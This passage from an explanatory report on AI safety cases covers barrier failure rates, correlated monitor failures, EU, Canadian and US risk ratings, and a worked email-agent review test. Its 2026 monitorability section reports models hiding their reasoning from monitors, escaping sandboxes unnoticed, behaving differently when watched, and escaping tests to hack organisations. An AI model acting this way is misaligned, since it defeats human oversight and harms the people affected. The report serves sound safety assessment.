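The barrier claim then depends partly on how quickly the developer responds. If people find a serious weakness six times a year and the developer takes five days to notice and fix each one, the safeguard is ineffective for about 30 days a year, or 8% of the time. A shut-off valve with a hidden fault for 8% of the year would have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 0.08, because demands on it arise at random. But people who know about a weakness in a safeguard will misuse the system during those 30 days, so an assessor should not use 0.08 as the pfd for deliberate misuse.

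### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another. If both were trained on much the same data, they may make the same mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from different AI models did not fail independently.

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, takes a harmful action in one task in 1,000. In tests, its monitor misses one harmful action in 100. If the agent and the monitor fail independently, a harmful action gets through about once in 100,000 tasks. Now suppose 10% of the agent's harmful actions come from misunderstandings that the monitor always shares. The monitor then misses 10.9% of harmful actions (all of the shared 10%, plus 1% of the rest), and one gets through about once in 9,200 tasks.

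The 10% is invented, and the real figure, like the beta factor for valves, is hard to estimate. A developer could collect mistakes the agent has actually made and count how many the monitor catches. Mistakes testers invent may be easier to spot, because the testers already know what is wrong. Using a model from another company may help, but the developer would still have to measure by how much.

Copies of the same model can also fail at the same time in different places. The three nuclear regulators warn of this for AI systems used at several reactors. If 50 hospitals use one model to suggest pump settings, a bad update could lead to wrong doses at all of them on the same day. Releasing the update to two hospitals first would give staff a chance to notice the problem, if it appeared during the trial.

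### Safeguards that change every day

In the misuse example, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours. Under the older approach, the system has to stay the same during and after the tests. The Sizewell B tests took about five minutes each, and at that pace one test rig could run only 288 tests on each day's version. If there were no failures, those tests would support a pfd of about 0.016 at 99% confidence.

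Automated tests of an AI filter are much faster, and a developer can run thousands at once, so running enough of them is less of a problem. Human attacks are harder to repeat, because a red team that spent three months on the safeguards can't do that again every day. Most of the team's results come from versions no longer in use, but stopping the updates would leave known weaknesses open.

The developer therefore needs evidence about how it makes changes as well as about each version. It could require every update to pass a fixed set of automated tests, keep the red team working on the current version, and withdraw any update that lets old attacks work again. This is similar to a predetermined change control plan. The main difference is that the FDA reviews a device maker's plan before the maker can use it, while the developer in the misuse example writes and enforces its own policies.

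### Monitoring and test environments in 2026

A monitor's record can also go out of date when the system it watches changes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning. In December 2026, AISI concluded from its tests of new models before release that several of the properties that make this review possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected.

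One reason is that models can do more without writing down their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the earlier models AISI tested. These figures come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's results. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

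AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what an agent can reach. A monitor saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The figure was 32% for another recent model, which AISI identified only by a code name, and below 15% for earlier models.

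The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos refused to try, and it refused in 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The figure an assessor should use depends on the claim. The 16% reflects the model's refusals as well as the sandbox and the monitor, so it is too low if someone could get the model to stop refusing.

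AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so neither figure is the failure rate of a real deployment. But the results show how evidence about a barrier can become outdated. An assessor who had used the earlier models to claim that fewer than 15% of attempts succeed would have been wrong by a factor of three for Mythos, even with the same sandbox and monitor.

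AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. This weakens the misuse case's claim that the assistant behaves the same in tests as in use. It doesn't disprove the claim, because the model in that case is hypothetical and the argument concerns one kind of harm. A developer making the claim now would need to test its own model for such differences.

AI agents have also acted outside real test environments. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had left a test and hacked three organisations, a week after OpenAI disclosed similar incidents (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). In August, OpenAI reported that two more of its models had escaped tests (Constantin, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026). AISI reported an incident of its own that month, in which agents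 running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

These cases show that a test environment will not always contain an agent just because its designers intended it to. A count of incidents does not give a failure rate, because that also requires the number of tests in which agents stayed within their limits.

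In AISI's incident, the researchers gave the agents internet access so the agents would have the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used it against real people. The main barrier between the agents and the outside world therefore seems to have been their willingness to keep to the task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then resumed most of its testing about two months after reporting the incident. By then it had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them.

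The tighter internet controls are probably the easiest of these changes to defend in a safety case, because an engineer can test them by trying to reach outside systems from within the test environment. The result does not depend on what the agent intends or writes down, though a capable agent may find a route that the engineer missed. AISI would need to retest the monitor with each new model, because its own results show how much the failure rate can change between models.

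## Rating an AI system below its automatic classification

Some rules give an AI system a high risk rating because of what people use it for, before anyone has looked at its safeguards. The European Union, Canada and the United States each allow a lower rating, but they differ on whether a working barrier is enough to justify it. AI developers face a similar question when they decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards.

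### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act lists particular uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to public benefits. A system intended for a listed use is high-risk by default. Its provider, usually the company that puts it on the market, may still sell it but must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four conditions, any one of which allows a provider to treat a listed system as not high-risk. The examples below come from the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026.

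| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting visa documents into fixed folders | Labelling the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of work a person has finished | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, and does not replace or influence them without proper human review | Comparing officials' past benefit decisions for quality control | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
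| It prepares for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions an official will need | Recommending how to decide the case |

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their reliability or performance at work. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for hiring decisions that depart from a company's usual pattern. It could qualify under the third condition, but it loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters.

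According to the draft, a provider can't exempt a system from the high-risk rating "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The human role matters only as evidence of what task the system performs. There is also no separate assessment of how dangerous the system is. A tool that ranks job applicants therefore stays high-risk even if recruiters read every application and the provider can prove the recruiters catch all its mistakes.

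This makes the exemption hard to abuse, because nobody can lower a rating by giving an optimistic estimate of how well people supervise the system. However, the rating also gives little information about the system's actual barriers. A program that files visa documents may be exempt even if it often puts them in the wrong folder, and according to the draft, an exempt system may still carry some risk.

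Under the draft, a provider also can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into several harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would classify the parts together if their joint output influences a decision about someone. The same applies to AI agents that work together. A provider also can't avoid the classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them.

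The exemption covers only the listed uses. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, can be high-risk under a different part of Article 6, where the four conditions do not apply. An infusion pump that uses AI to suggest doses would probably fall under that part.

### What the provider must write down, and what others can see

Before putting an exempt system on the market, the provider must document its assessment. Under the Commission's draft, the document should state the system's intended purpose, why it falls under a listed use, which condition exempts it and why, and why it does not profile anyone. National authorities can demand this document.

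The provider must also register the system in a public EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping this duty for exempt systems, but the European Parliament and the Council reinstated it, according to the e-alert *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the duty but shortens the database entry.

The current form, on the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, still requires the provider to state the system's purpose and the condition that exempts it. The amendment removed the short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of countries where the system is available. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, reproduces both items from the earlier text. A hospital or journalist who looks up a system can now see that its provider calls the task "preparatory" but not why. The full assessment may explain the reasons well, but only an authority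 has the right to request it.

The European Commission's *Article 80* requires an authority with sufficient reason to doubt an exemption to evaluate the system. If the system turns out to be high-risk, the provider must bring it into line with the rules. A provider that misclassified it to avoid those rules faces a fine.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment to the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding, and it planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke warned in June that the exemption could be narrower than many providers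 expect.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada gives credit for barriers, but only as a group. Federal departments must fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, sets a maximum raw score of 169 for the answers to 65 questions about risk. Another 41 questions about mitigations, such as audit trails, privacy protection and ways to appeal, give a mitigation score of at most 77.

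The tool deducts 15% from the raw score if the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III and anything higher is Level IV.

Suppose a department wants a system to help decide which benefit claims to examine more closely, and its raw score is 90. With 62 mitigation points, just above the 80% mark, the calculation is:

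90 × 0.85 = 76.5

76.5 / 169 = 45%, which is Level II

| Raw score | Mitigation score | Score after any deduction | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (53%) | 61 (79%) | 90 (53%) | III |
| 90 (53%) | 62 (81%) | 76.5 (45%) | II |
| 110 (65%) | 62 (81%) | 93.5 (55%) | III |

One mitigation point determines whether the first system is rated Level II or Level III, while the riskier system stays at Level III either way. The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and it moves a system from Level III to Level II only if the raw score is below about 59%.

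A weakness of the scoring is that mitigation points are interchangeable and aren't tied to the risks the mitigations are supposed to reduce. A department can lose 15 of the 77 points and still get the full deduction, so it could score nothing on consultation, which is worth ten. It could also miss the points for whichever measure would have caught the most serious mistakes.

Departments that don't know the answer to a question are told to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unconfirmed barrier gets little or no credit, but on risk questions it can give a department a lower rating for knowing less about its system. ONR has a safer rule, which is to treat an undetected fault as present until a test would reveal it.

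The rules for reviewing and publishing the assessment are better. The department fills in the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes into use, to check that the answers match what it built. It must publish the final result and update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Only a new assessment with updated information can change a system's level, so meeting the requirements for Level III does not by itself move a system to Level II.

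The deduction does not always affect the level. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, from an older version of the tool, a system for managing employment insurance work had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. It got no deduction but was still rated Level I.

### Uses that US agencies presume to be high-impact

US federal agencies have more room for judgement. On 3 April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum on agencies' use of AI, summarised in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025). The memorandum defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a "principal basis" for certain decisions or actions, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*.

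The memo presumes that some uses are high-impact. In health care, these include medically relevant functions of devices and the diagnosis or treatment of patients, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. High-impact systems need testing before deployment, continued monitoring and human oversight. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they complied, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

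An agency can determine that a particular use is not high-impact, or its chief AI officer can waive one or more of the required practices. The agency must publish both decisions with a justification, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. A waiver changes what the agency must do but not the rating, much like a deviation from the NRC's Action Matrix. A waiver is the more honest choice for an agency that accepts the risk is high but can't meet a requirement in time.

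The phrase "principal basis" gives the human role more weight than the EU's draft does. Suppose a veterans' hospital uses AI to mark suspicious areas on scans. If radiologists record a diagnosis before they see the marks, the hospital can argue that the AI is not the principal basis for treatment. If they open only the scans that the AI has marked, that argument fails, because the AI alone determines which scans no radiologist sees.

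Many cases will fall between these two. A radiologist who sees the marks first may believe the decision is her own and still accept most of the AI's mistakes, as radiologists did in the mammography experiment. A job description that gives radiologists the final decision is weak evidence that they make it, so the hospital should publish how often they reject wrong marks.

### Capability thresholds at AI developers

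Large AI developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Automated tests can show that a weak model is well below a threshold. But once a model gets nearly everything right, the tests can't show whether it is just below the threshold or far above it, and staff have to decide on other grounds.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes such a case. One of the company's thresholds was the ability to do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers. The model had reached the ceiling of most of the automated tests of this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 respondents thought better tools could make the model a replacement for such a researcher within three months.

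The staff knew the work and had used the model, so their opinion is useful evidence. But by the formula for failure-free tests, 16 answers out of 16 are compatible with up to 17% of similar staff disagreeing. More importantly, the survey measured staff's beliefs about the model. They worked for the same company, which had an interest in the answer, and anything they had all overlooked would have affected every response. A stronger test would give the model several weeks of a junior researcher's actual work and have outsiders judge the results.

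Assessors can also raise a rating as a precaution. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for them. It had clearly ruled this out for earlier models but could no longer do so. An unnecessary safeguard costs money and annoys some users, but a missing one could contribute to a disaster, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before lowering a rating than before raising one.

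### An agent that answers customers' emails

The following example uses invented numbers. A company wants an AI agent to draft replies to customers' emails about their orders. The agent can look up names, addresses and payment histories. Drafting these replies is probably not a listed use in the EU, so the company uses its own rating tool. If the agent also assessed customers' creditworthiness, it could well be on the list, and human approval alone would not take it off the list.

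The tool rates the agent "high" because the agent reads messages from outsiders, has access to personal records and writes text that leaves the company. A high rating requires a full privacy review before launch. The assessor claims that "medium" is enough, because an employee approves each message before it goes out.

The assessor first checks the form and finds no question about approval, so giving credit for approval would not count it twice. The assessor then considers whether customer data could leave by another route. An agent that can open web pages could put a customer's address into a web request, and no reviewer would see it. The company removes the agent's web access and stops it from changing records. An engineer with the agent's permissions then tries to send an email without approval and fails.

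The company's definition of "medium" allows at most two messages in four weeks that reveal one customer's details to another. In a trial, two people checked 4,000 drafts with no time limit and found 20 that would have done this. The agent will write 1,000 drafts each working day, or 20,000 in four weeks, so about 100 of them will contain another customer's details. To stay within the limit, reviewers can miss no more than 2% of those.

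To measure this, the company plants 300 bad drafts among the reviewers' ordinary work, 15 a day for 20 working days. Testers model these drafts on the 20 real mistakes. The mail system holds the drafts back even if someone approves them.

| Planted drafts missed | Share of bad drafts that reviewers miss | Bad messages sent in four weeks | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | At most 1%, with 95% confidence | Up to 1 | Medium |
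| 12 of 300 | About 4%, and at most 6.4% with 95% confidence | About 4, and up to 6 | High |

With no misses, the claim has some margin. Finding 20 bad drafts in 4,000 is consistent with a true rate high enough to produce about 145 in four weeks, but 1% of 145 is still fewer than two drafts.

With 12 misses, approval is still useful because it stops at least 93 of every 100 bad drafts, but that isn't enough to justify "medium", even on the best estimate. The assessor should look at what the reviewers missed. Suppose 40 of the planted drafts had another customer's invoice attached, all 12 misses were among those 40, and reviewers seldom opened the attachments. The company could then stop the agent from attaching files.

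It could not then drop those 40 drafts and claim a perfect score on the other 260, because that would mean choosing which results to count after seeing them. It needs to test the changed system with 300 new drafts.

The test may make reviewers look better at catching bad drafts than they normally are. Planting 15 bad drafts a day on top of about five real ones gives them four times as many as usual, which may keep them alert. Planting five a day would be more realistic but would take 12 weeks. The company could reasonably accept the shorter test if it continued to plant a few drafts after launch.

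### Reviewers' time and independence

During the test, four reviewers each handle about 250 drafts in a seven-hour day, or about 100 seconds per draft. If the company later leaves the work to two people, each will have about 50 seconds per draft, and the test results will no longer apply to their work. A busy week before Christmas could have the same effect without anyone deciding to change the system. The company therefore needs to limit each reviewer to 250 drafts a day and make any extra drafts wait.

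Reviewers also need information that does not come from the agent. Suppose the agent opens the wrong customer's record, writes a reply from it and shows the reviewer that same record for comparison. The reply will match the record, so even a careful reviewer will approve it. The review screen should look up the record independently, using the address on the incoming email. An AI summary of the draft would be a poor substitute for reading it, especially if the same model wrote the summary.

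The people who set up the test and approve the rating should also be independent. The reviewers' manager should not choose the planted drafts, and the head of the project, who wants to launch, should not sign the lower rating.

The 300 drafts imitate accidental errors, so they are weak evidence about deliberate attacks, such as an outsider wording an email to trick the agent into revealing someone else's record. In this example, a red team makes 40 such attempts. Three produce a bad draft, and the reviewers stop all three. That is encouraging, but three drafts are far too few to estimate how often reviewers would stop such drafts.

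A simpler barrier, letting the agent open only the record of the customer it is answering, might be more effective. It would make most mix-ups impossible however tired the reviewers were, and someone who tricked the agent would learn much less. The engineers expect building this to take until June. The assessor makes that date a condition of the lower rating because the company may otherwise lose interest once the agent is running.

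### The decision and when it expires

If the reviewers miss none of the planted drafts, the assessor can reasonably argue for "medium", but only for the system as tested. If they miss 12, the rating stays "high" and the company has to either complete the privacy review or fix the problem and test again.

After launch, the company plants one bad draft each working day. If reviewers miss two in any four weeks, the rating returns to "high". Reviewers who miss 1% of bad drafts would trigger this by chance in fewer than 2% of four-week periods. If their miss rate rose to 6%, they would trigger it in about one period in three, so the check would probably take a few months to detect the decline. The check is a useful backstop but too slow to replace the limit on workload.

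The lower rating also lasts only until the next update to the AI model. A new model may make fewer obvious mistakes and more plausible ones, and the reviewers' record of catching the old mistakes would then overstate how well they catch the new ones. Even a better model can weaken the barrier, because people who rarely see a bad draft have less reason to read closely. After the update, the company has to repeat the audit of drafts and the planted test.

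This is practical only if the company controls when the update happens. It should ask its supplier for a fixed version of the model and test the new version while the old one is still running. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the company may learn of an update only after the evidence has expired. In that case the assessor should probably leave the rating at "high".

With no planted drafts missed, the written record could be as short as this:

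> The tool suggested a high rating, but we have rated the risk medium from 1 March because a person approves every message, which the tool does not take into account. Reviewers caught all 300 drafts planted between 1 and 26 February, and we expect at most two privacy mistakes to reach customers in four weeks. However, on 12 February one reviewer approved 40 drafts in ten minutes. None was bad, but he cannot have read them properly. The red team's attempts produced only three bad drafts, so we also know little about deliberate attacks. The medium rating holds only if each reviewer handles at most 250 drafts a day, the review screen finds the customer's record independently, and the agent gets no new tools or permissions. Reviewers must also miss fewer than two planted drafts in any four weeks, and access must be limited to one record at a time by 30 June. The rating returns to high at the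 next model update, when a condition is broken or on 31 August, whichever comes first. The head of privacy, who has no part in the email project, signed the rating.

After reading the entry about 12 February, the next assessor may ask for a minimum reading time or check whether that reviewer's planted drafts happened to be easy.

A failed test also needs a record. Otherwise, someone could repeat the test on the same system until it happened to pass one month.
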